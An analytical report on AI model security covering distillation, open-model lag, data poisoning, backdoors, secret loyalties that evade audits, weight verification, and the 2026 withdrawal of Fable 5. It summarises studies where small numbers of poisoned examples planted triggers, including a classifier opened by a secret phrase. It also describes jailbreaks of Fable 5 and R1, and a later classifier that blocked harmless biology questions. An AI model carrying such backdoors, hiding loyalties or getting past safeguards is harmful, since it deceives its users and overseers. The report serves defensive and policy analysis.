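Even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than distillers, because honest customers are far more numerous. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It will flag 21,600 distiller accounts and about 49,900 others, so about 70% of the flagged accounts will belong to honest customers.

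This matters because the agencies suggest that a provider could shorten the reasoning it shows a suspected distiller, vary the style of its answers, or send the suspect's requests to a weaker model without saying so. For confirmed distillers, it may alter the answers themselves. Secrecy makes these measures effective, since a distiller who knew about them would open another account. But a customer who is wrongly suspected can't appeal against something she doesn't know about. She gets worse help with her code and may conclude that the model is bad. Anthropic says it is designing countermeasures that won't make the service worse for legitimate customers, but it hasn't shown how well they work.

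Stricter identity checks do more visible harm, especially to people who can't easily prove who they are or where they live. Hiding a model's reasoning makes its conclusions harder for everyone to check. Sharing data between companies would expose campaigns that spread their requests over several services, but it conflicts with privacy. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises customers that it won't pass their inputs and outputs to the companies whose models it hosts.

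These measures can make distillation slower and more expensive, but they are unlikely to stop a well-funded competitor completely, because the provider still has to answer customers' queries. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has trained a model on what it extracted, others can distil from that model instead. If its weights are public, no American provider will see the traffic.

### How far behind open models are

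Researchers usually measure the lag by taking a leading open-weight model and finding when a closed model first performed as well. Epoch AI has done this with an index that combines many tests of general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag in hacking ability, as does a later Epoch study by Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

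| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
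| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

AISI had earlier measured a six-to-ten-month lag in hacking ability for open models released between January and September 2025. Its newer figure suggests that the gap narrowed. It is unclear whether the narrowing has continued, because Barry's figure is at the upper end of AISI's range and the two figures come from different tests.

AISI did little to get the best out of the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. It treats the network attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them. Both results cover only hacking. By contrast, *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. If that holds for Epoch's index, the four-month gap could be closer to eight months. The post also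 warns that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve them badly, which would make the gap look too large.

An average lag is also a poor guide to how soon open models will match a sudden jump. AISI measured how long open models took to match closed models from late 2025 and early 2026. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded. AISI says its results cannot predict when open models will match those advances.

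Kimi K3 was an early test of this. The hacking results described earlier come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the browser-engine test. GLM-5.2 had scored 24%, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average as 76%. Unlike the best closed models, K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

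K3 did better on the simulated company network, but one complete success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a way through. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests.

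K3 was therefore well behind in the most dangerous skill when general measures put open models only about four months behind. One possible reason is that providers block many requests about hacking, so a model trained on their outputs gets few good examples. Alternatively, Moonshot may just have concentrated on ordinary coding.

### What stronger security buys

The weights of a closed model keep an ability out of general use only until somebody steals and publishes them, distils the ability into an open model, or discovers it independently and publishes the result. The earliest of these ends the secret:

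*T* = min(*T*<sub>theft</sub>, *T*<sub>distillation</sub>, *T*<sub>discovery</sub>)

Better security against theft does not delay distillation or stop open models from catching up. If an open model would have caught up anyway, a later theft adds little risk.

The table shows how much difference this makes, using invented probabilities of theft. It assumes that theft is equally likely at any time of year, that the thief publishes the weights, and that open models match the closed one through distillation or discovery after a fixed period. Each cell gives the average number of months the ability stays secret.

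| Open models catch up after | 10% chance of theft a year | 5% chance of theft a year | No theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.93 | 3.97 | 4 |
| 12 months | 11.4 | 11.7 | 12 |
| 5 years | 46.6 | 52.9 | 60 |

Halving the chance of theft keeps the ability secret six months longer on average if the lag is five years, but about one day longer if the lag is four months. Perfect security would add about two days in the four-month case. Security would add much more only if theft were very likely. With a four-month lag and a 90% chance of theft a year, the ability would stay secret for 2.8 months on average, and perfect security would add 1.2 months.

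Lengthening the lag does more. If blocking distillation stretched it from four months to six, the average in the first row would rise by nearly two months, even with a 10% chance of theft. But the six-month figure is only an assumption about how much student models depend on their teachers. If Moonshot is right about how it built K3, blocking distillation would add much less.

On these figures, spending heavily to guard one released model looks like poor value. Supporters of strong security have good replies, the most important of which concerns models the public cannot use. Nobody outside the company can distil a model they cannot query, and competitors may not even know what it can do. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before selling access, and open models catch up four months after that, a theft on the first day would spread the ability ten months early. The published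 lags leave out the period of internal use because they start when a closed model is released.

The table also covers only one theft of one model. An intruder who remains in a developer's network can take each new model as it appears. If the developer trains a better model every four months, the intruder can take nine in three years, and a rival that would otherwise have stayed four months behind has no lag during that time. Removing the intruder protects the developer's entire lead for as long as the intruder would have stayed. This matters most if the models can speed up AI research.

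Finally, a few months can be enough time to prevent a lot of harm. AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders repair half of the remaining flaws each month. If an open model catches up after four months, about 63 flaws are left for attackers to find. If a thief publishes the closed model's weights after one month, 500 are left. Attackers may also be able to use the open model cheaply. AISI estimated that a long run against its simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

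Some repairs are slower. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that in December 2026 US agencies and eight large technology companies urged organisations to move quickly to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, following recent advances in cryptography. He adds that new AI abilities might have terrifying consequences if American closed models did not have a large lead. A browser maker can release a repair in days, but changing the encryption in banks, power stations and old medical equipment takes years, and a four-month lead covers only the start of that work. The lead also doesn't help organisations that have no access to the closed model, or that don't install the repairs others make with it.

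## Who can tell whether a model has been tampered with

As open models catch up with closed ones, more organisations can choose between a service they can't inspect and a downloaded model that strangers may have altered. Either way, they rely on the model not having been tampered with, and keeping a model secret isn't enough to ensure that.

### Sabotage and subversion

IAPS divides attacks on integrity into two kinds. Sabotage makes a model worse, for instance less intelligent or more expensive to run. Subversion makes it serve the attacker. A developer would probably notice sabotage, because it runs standard tests on each new model and would see the scores drop, but a subverted model can score as well as it did before.

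The crudest form of tampering is a political bias that affects many answers, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays inactive until its trigger appears. For example, a coding model might add security flaws only to code that appears to belong to the US government. A model with a secret loyalty has an undisclosed aim, such as advancing the interests of a state or an executive. In the most advanced form, the model itself decides when and how to act. IAPS thinks current models cannot scheme on somebody's behalf like this, but that models may gain the ability in the near future.

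A 2026 position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, defines the problem more broadly, as any model that advances a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing about the loyalty. Researchers have trained simple secret loyalties into open-weight models. The paper also mentions the case of Grok 4, a deployed frontier model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which consulted Musk's views before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this. The case is weak evidence of a secret loyalty because nobody has shown that anyone planted the behaviour.

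### Points of entry

An attacker can interfere at any stage from the collection of training data to the servers that answer users.

| Where the attacker interferes | Access needed | Checks that might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Public text for the main training run | None inside the company | Filtering the data and recording where it came from |
| Examples for later training | Usually an insider's | Limiting who can change the data, and reviewing changes |
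| The weights file | Permission to write to storage | Comparing the file with a signed copy, or its error rate with the training log |
| The servers that run the model | Control of the service | Checking the hash of the model they have loaded |

The public web is the easiest place for an attacker to start, but he can't know whether his text will get past the filters or have the effect he wants. IAPS calls this "spray and pray". It gives the example of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code repositories, which gave users a way past the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1. The source for this is an account he co-wrote.

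An insider who poisons later training data is more likely to succeed, since he can read the filters and write examples that pass them. IAPS suspects that companies also check this data less carefully. It considers states the most likely attackers but focuses particularly on executives, who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Checks run entirely by the company offer little protection against its own executives.

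### How much poison it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and trained the larger ones on proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

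The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's. If the backdoor had required a fixed percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned a finished model with eight billion weights to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

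Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Frontier models are many times larger than the ones tested, and earlier work found it harder to plant behaviour such as writing insecure code than to plant gibberish. In one of the study's experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic also thinks an attacker's main problem is getting documents into the training data, rather than the number needed, since someone sure of getting one web page in could make that page longer.

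Insiders don't have that problem. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, studied the kind of classifier that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests. They trained a small open model on up to about 33,000 examples to recognise questions about biological weapons. Adding 32 poisoned examples was enough to make it let through almost any harmful request that contained a secret phrase. Halving or quartering the training set did not change the number needed.

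They then repeated the experiment with one of Anthropic's internal datasets and a newer model. With 32 poisoned examples, the classifier let through 67 of 100 harmful requests, and with 128 it let through all 100. Neither classifier became much worse at stopping ordinary attacks, so testers might well have approved both before release. Bowers and colleagues ran each version of this internal experiment only once, and they used fixed sets of attacks instead of human testers, who might have noticed something. Even so, the result is a serious problem for closed models, whose protection against misuse depends heavily on such classifiers.

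Spot checks would probably miss this much poison. If 32 of 33,000 examples are bad, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 9% chance of seeing one. Reading 1,000 raises the chance to about 63%, but the reviewer still has to recognise the bad example. A program can read all 33,000, but Bowers and colleagues did not test this. They suggest restricting access to the dataset, a case where secrecy would help protect integrity.

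Testing suspicious data on its own can also mislead. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained only on poisoned examples misbehaved in 6.7% of its answers when given the trigger, compared with 4.3% before training. When poisoned examples made up a fifth of the training mixture, the rate was 15.7%. A developer who trained a test model only on the suspicious batch might conclude that the batch was nearly harmless.

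Some poisoned training data is hard to detect even when all of it is available to inspect. IAPS describes an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. Developers therefore can't assume that data is clean just because a filter accepted it. Keeping a full record of the training data is still worthwhile, because investigators can re-examine it when they have better tools.

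### What a hash and a signature prove

A hash, a short string computed from a file, detects later changes to the file but not poisoned training. For a toy model with four weights, 12, 7, 30 and 5, the developer could multiply the first weight by 1, the second by 2 and so on, add the results, and take the remainder after dividing by 97. The sum is 136, so the developer publishes 39 as the hash.

Now an attacker changes the 7 to an 8 and uploads the altered model to a download site. The sum becomes 138 and the hash becomes 41. Anyone who compares that hash with the published 39 can tell that the file isn't the developer's.

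But suppose the attacker had poisoned the training data months earlier, and training itself had produced the weights 12, 8, 30 and 5. The developer would then publish 41 as the hash. Every user who checked would also get 41, even though their copy contained the backdoor.

The toy hash is easy to defeat, since raising the first weight by two and lowering the second by one gives 39 again. Real hashes are far longer, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. But a stronger hash doesn't help in the second case, because the file is the one the developer made.

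If a developer publishes a hash next to the download, an intruder who controls the page can replace both. A digital signature lets users detect this. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and users check the signature with a public key they got elsewhere. The intruder can't sign another file as the developer unless he also steals the private key. IAPS recommends that developers sign the copies of a model they save during training and verify them at each stage, which would expose a poisoned copy substituted between stages.

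Many legitimate copies will also fail the check, because people often compress an open model to run on cheaper hardware or fine-tune it for their own work, and either changes the hash. Those who publish such versions can sign them and say which original they started from. Users then have to trust the publisher as well as the original developer, though for compression they may be able to repeat the conversion and see whether they get the same file.

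A provenance record lists which data went into a model, where the data came from, who added it, and which earlier model the training started from. Each entry can include the hash of the one before, which makes the record hard to rewrite. If someone later changes the third entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fourth. A developer who discovers a trigger could search the recorded data for it, find out who added the poisoned data, and check which other models were trained on data from the same source.

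The training record lists a poisoned document as accurately as any other, so it doesn't show that the data was good. Repeating the training from that record would probably bring back the backdoor. Outsiders who can't see the data may get a signed statement about it, but the statement is only as reliable as the developer.

### Which model is answering

Customers of a closed service don't have a file to hash. They can ask the same set of questions every week, but the answers could change for many innocent reasons. The provider may have updated the model, moved to a cheaper version, or deliberately sent the customer to a weaker model, as American agencies suggest doing with suspected distillers.

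People who rent an open model from a hosting company are in a better position, because they can run the published weights themselves and compare the answers. Suppose the real model answers yes to a certain question 70% of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 60% of the time. A customer who asked the host that question about 170 times would detect the substitute in four cases out of five, with a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest host. Asking many different questions would usually make the test more sensitive.

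This works against a host that saves money by serving a smaller model, but not against one that serves a backdoored copy, because the copy can answer normally unless the trigger appears. To rule out such a copy, the customer needs to know exactly which file the server has loaded.

The confidential-computing chips described earlier could let customers check which weights a service is running. The chips already sign a record of the software they have loaded, and that record could include a hash of the weights. The customer's program would compare that hash with the one the developer had signed. A closed developer could do the same, since publishing a hash doesn't reveal the weights. If outside auditors had examined the weights, customers could confirm that they were using the model the auditors saw. They would still have to trust the chip maker, and the record would also need to cover the software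 and hidden instructions around the model, which can change its behaviour even when the weights are unchanged.

### What audits find

If someone tampered with the model before the developer signed it, only examining the data or the model can reveal the tampering. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open model to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. Each model showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition.

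The two researchers then tried to detect the secret loyalty using only the models' inputs and outputs. Among other methods, they asked the models directly about hidden loyalties, wrote the beginning of an answer for them to finish, and had them write both sides of a conversation. Nothing worked when the auditor knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or even what activated it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded in five of 30 attempts (17%).

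An automated auditor that held whole conversations did no better until it knew both the politician and the condition. Even then the result was hard to interpret, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of these audits before the researchers had trained it. Three versions that they trained on mostly harmless data showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of suitable conversations, but in only three of 300 automated audits.

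An auditor could test every pairing from a list of possible beneficiaries and conditions. With 50 beneficiaries, 100 conditions and 20 conversations per pair, the search would take 100,000 conversations. At an assumed dollar per conversation, it would cost $100,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford, although Lamerton and Roger consider a search over even a moderately broad list too expensive. Guessing the right condition is the greater difficulty, and for the three diluted models even the right guess would seldom have helped.

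Checking the training data worked better. A language model rated how worrying each conversation was in random samples of 100. When 3% of the data was poisoned, it gave its highest rating to three conversations, one of which was poisoned. That would be enough to start an investigation, but only the developer could run this check. Lamerton and Roger also warn that subtler poison might evade it.

Their loyalty was also much harder to plant than an ordinary backdoor. In the same kind of model, a fixed trigger phrase worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations to reach a 70% success rate. For now, an attacker who wants flexible behaviour has to use more poisoned training data, which leaves more for an inspection to find, though an attacker with better data might need less.

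In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested audits more broadly. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best extra tool.

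These figures may overstate the auditor's ability, because it knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and could guess wrong nine times. We also can't tell from them how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour by reading descriptions of it. The gain largely disappeared for models that had learned from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing.

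Tools that examine a model's internals helped the agent less than the best tools that only send the model text. This reduces the advantage of open models, whose internals researchers can inspect. Open models still have an advantage because the best tool has the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which many closed services don't let their customers do.

Researchers have had more success with simple backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a scanner from Microsoft caught 36 of 41 models whose triggers always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner gets a model to repeat poisoned examples it memorised in training, then looks for phrases that have an unusual effect on it. It may miss triggers that depend on context. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm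 rate of 20%. If someone scanned the more than 200,000 text models on Hugging Face, even a rate of 1% would produce about 2,000 false alarms.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a backdoor involving Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. Comparing the model's internal activity with that of a second model made that text stand out, so combining methods may help.

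A newer approach examines the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for patterns that fine-tuning leaves in the weights and recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The method failed when the attacker had trained the backdoor specifically to avoid it. An attacker can usually do this once a detection method is public, because he can run the method on his own model before releasing it.

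### Trust in foreign open models

Governments worry most about tampering when the developer is under a rival state's influence. A signature doesn't help in that case, because it only confirms that the file came from the company they distrust. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that Chinese models threaten American national security and names seven leading developers, all in China, where the ruling party doesn't accept independent centres of power. Its argument combines measurements of the models with claims about what the party wants from them.

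Its clearest measurement comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. This is a good reason not to give such an agent access to passwords or important files. But a buyer can't work out from the ratio alone how often an agent would fail. It could mean that the American agents failed in 1% of attempts and DeepSeek's in 12%, or 5% and 60%. The finding also covers only one of the seven developers, and models that are now more than a year old.

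The measurement isn't evidence of a backdoor either. Anyone can exploit an agent that obeys malicious instructions, including criminals who attack Chinese companies, whereas a spy would prefer a weakness that only he could use. Poor safety training explains the result without any order from Beijing. CNAS also says the models' agreement with party ideology increases with every release. Testers can measure that too, but the bias may come from censorship rules, the training text or a plan to influence foreigners.

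CNAS argues that widespread use of Chinese models would give Beijing leverage and create weaknesses for its intelligence services to exploit, even if no official did anything. This is plausible for organisations that come to rely on future Chinese releases. It is less plausible for someone who keeps a fixed copy on an isolated machine, where a hidden weakness would be difficult to exploit from abroad.

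By June 2026 the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months late. CNAS wants a classified testing programme and assessments within 72 hours of a release. Three days is enough to measure bias and obedience to malicious instructions, but probably not to find a well-hidden backdoor, given how poorly auditors did against models with planted loyalties. A clean report might therefore make buyers more confident than they should be.

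Buyers outside both countries have the same problem with American companies. A European ministry that uses a closed American model has to trust a company that answers to the US government, and can't examine the weights itself. The ministry can at least run whatever tests exist on a Chinese open model, and run better ones when they appear.

### Whether integrity should come first

There is a case for ranking integrity above confidentiality, though IAPS doesn't do so. A thief gets one model, which loses value as better ones appear, while someone who secretly controls a popular model can reach all its users, who will go on trusting it. IAPS imagines a coding assistant that adds subtle flaws to American software for nine months before anyone notices. The developer could withdraw the model in a day, but every program it had worked on would remain under suspicion.

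The comparison leaves out how likely each attack is to succeed. If subversion did 10 times as much harm as theft but was 20 times less likely to work, theft would still cause the larger expected loss. The comparison also assumes that the thief keeps the model private.

Hidden control is also easier to detect the more often the model acts on it. Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 million conversations a day, and one in 10,000 of its disloyal answers prompts an investigation. If it is disloyal in one conversation in a million, an investigation starts about every 100 days, compared with every day if it is disloyal in one in 10,000. An attacker can avoid this by making the model disloyal only when it sees a secret trigger, but then has to get the trigger in front of the model wherever it is meant to act, which limits how many users the attacker can affect.

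Defenders have other advantages. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned data before the defender inspects the dataset and the finished model. The position paper on secret loyalties adds that a secret loyalty serves a particular actor, so auditors know roughly what to look for. Organisations can also have models from different companies check one another's work, since an attacker who has subverted one model probably hasn't subverted the others.

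These advantages help only defenders who use them. A developer that kept no record of its training data can't inspect it later, and customers of a closed service can't inspect it at all. Lamerton and Roger's best method failed in five attempts out of six, even with knowledge of whom the model served. Open weights help here because the attacker can't change the copies that researchers already have, though researchers may find the backdoor only after it has done damage.

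The same measures often protect a model against both theft and tampering, so a developer seldom has to choose between the two. These measures include limiting who can reach the weights, requiring two people to approve changes and keeping logs that nobody can alter. Theft can also lead to tampering, because someone who has stolen a model can train a disloyal version of it in private and then try to swap it for the original.

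When a developer lacks the money or staff time to protect both integrity and confidentiality fully, integrity matters more for models that write software for many organisations or help train other models, since a subverted model could pass its loyalty on to its successors. Confidentiality matters more for a model that could help a small group make a weapon. If the developer has already published the weights, the effort is better spent helping users check what they have downloaded.

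## Access that can be withdrawn and weights that cannot

A model can stay secret and free of tampering and still be unavailable when somebody needs it. In June 2026, the US government told the developer of two closed models to cut off foreign users, and the developer switched the models off for everyone.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

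Researchers at Amazon got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government heard about this, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter, which it received at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. The company now needed a licence before it could let any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

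The order still allowed American customers to use the models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore disabled both models for everyone, leaving older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 running. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and he recorded that his access ended at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

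On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Commerce kept the power to reimpose the controls, according to the newsletter Silicon Sands News.

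Fable 5 was more restricted when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The company admitted that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints that the model now also refused basic biology questions.

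### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company without first writing a public rule. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers know of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

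It is also unclear whether anything was exported. Fable 5's weights never left the servers, and customers received only answers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. The law professor Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. He still considers the government's legal framework plausible at first sight. Export law covers information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify.

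No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). A letter from Congress to Lutnick had also questioned the new use of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

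### A recall or a lost tool

The order's supporters saw it as a recall of a dangerous product. Rozenshtein relates the account of David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, who said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks called the danger the "operability of a cyber weapon". If he was right, being able to switch the model off in an evening was a great advantage, which nobody would have had if the weights had been published or stolen.

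Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. It reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But if the tests are accurate, the recall removed little danger, because an attacker could have immediately switched to another model, including one from Moonshot, a Chinese company over which Lutnick had no authority.

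In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It objected to this recall because it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also argued that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially stop their new releases.

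Woodward and Rogoyski write that the order forced businesses that had built the models into their work to stop mid-task that evening, usually without any contractual remedy. Organisations that had been using Mythos 5 defensively to find vulnerabilities lost it for at least two weeks. Axios reports that the cut-off weakened American allies' cyber capabilities.

Some customers may not have known they depended on Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check whether sales platforms or coding tools were calling the model in the background, especially if those tools adopted the newest model automatically. Opus 4.8 was available as a substitute, but a company in a regulated industry might have to test it again before using it for the same work.

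### Copies that nobody can recall

A downloaded open model would have kept working through an order like this one, as it would if its developer raised prices or failed. Woodward and Rogoyski think companies should plan for such a failure, because frontier developers depend heavily on investors' confidence. Both expect, though, that somebody would probably buy a developer in trouble. A copy offers less protection against a ban by its owner's own government, because a bank or hospital would probably stop using a banned model even though the file would still run.

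A drawback of open weights is that nobody can recall a faulty copy. Anthropic could deploy its new classifier for every Fable 5 user at once, whereas each owner of an open model has to install and test the repaired file. Anyone who fine-tuned the old version also has to repeat that work on the new one.

One original model can have many modified versions. Silicon Sands News cites a US congressional commission's finding that by March 2026 Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. If all of them had inherited a flaw and 90% were repaired, more than 10,000 flawed versions would remain on the site, along with an unknown number of private copies.

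Some owners have good reasons to keep an old version. A hospital that has spent months checking a model for one task may prefer a known weakness to a new model that behaves differently. It can often protect itself by filtering the old model's inputs or cutting off its internet access. Customers of a closed service have less choice. People who had tested Fable 5 before 12 June got back a product with different filters.

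### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Using a copy of the weights also requires hardware that can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) each. Holding them in memory takes 18 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

The published files are somewhat larger, partly because the four-bit format stores an extra scaling number for each small group of weights. The chip rental company Hyperstack measured them at 1,561 gigabytes. Holding them takes 20 of the 80-gigabyte accelerators, with only 39 gigabytes to spare. The model also needs working memory for every conversation in progress, so a useful system has to be larger.

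According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the model uses 104 billion weights for each token, less than 4% of the total. This saves a lot of computing but not much memory, because the next token may need different weights.

One user ran K3 on 16 Nvidia H200 accelerators with 141 gigabytes of memory each. According to the deployment report, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, the weights took up about 103 gigabytes on each accelerator, leaving 38 for everything else. One of the two programs the user tried for running the model failed because of a memory bug.

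Hyperstack ran K3 for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use. This was a "spot" price, meaning the owner of the machines can usually take them back at short notice. That arrangement is reasonable for an experiment but not for an emergency service. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. If Hyperstack's price was for the minimum of eight accelerators, 64 would cost about $4.5 million a year at the same rate.

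Smaller models are much easier to keep in reserve. The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up about 60 gigabytes and fit on a single 80-gigabyte accelerator. An organisation that mainly needs to summarise documents may do better with a model like that than with a copy of K3 it can't afford to run.

New models may also need new software. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) says K3's unusual design broke most assumptions in the programs that run large models. Developers of those programs worked with Moonshot and Nvidia to have support ready on launch day. An organisation that saves the weights for an emergency should therefore save a working version of the software with them. It should also check the licence, since Moonshot published K3 under its own terms.

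Users also have to download the model before the emergency, in case the download site fails or has to remove it. K3's files take about 21 minutes to download at 10 gigabits per second and about 35 hours at 100 megabits per second. Getting enough accelerators can take far longer, and the United States restricts exports of the best ones.

### Outages, overload and retirement

Most interruptions don't involve a government. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. The 18 days without Fable 5 equaled about 49 years of downtime at that rate, so a customer who planned only around the service's usual reliability would have been badly unprepared.

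Overload and physical damage can make each other worse. Suppose a provider has five equal data centres, each running at 80% of capacity. If a fire, a power failure or an attack closes one, the other four can carry the whole load by running at full capacity. If all five were running at 90%, the remaining four would need 112.5% of their capacity, and some customers would have to wait or go without.

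Providers also ration and retire models. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic at first let subscribers use it for up to half of their weekly limits and planned to charge separately after a week. It later extended the included access by several days. Customers of a retired model may get months of notice, but if they can't buy the weights, they still have to switch to something else.

The table compares a closed service with an open model that the user rents or runs at home.

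| Event | Closed service | Open model from a hosting company | Open model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
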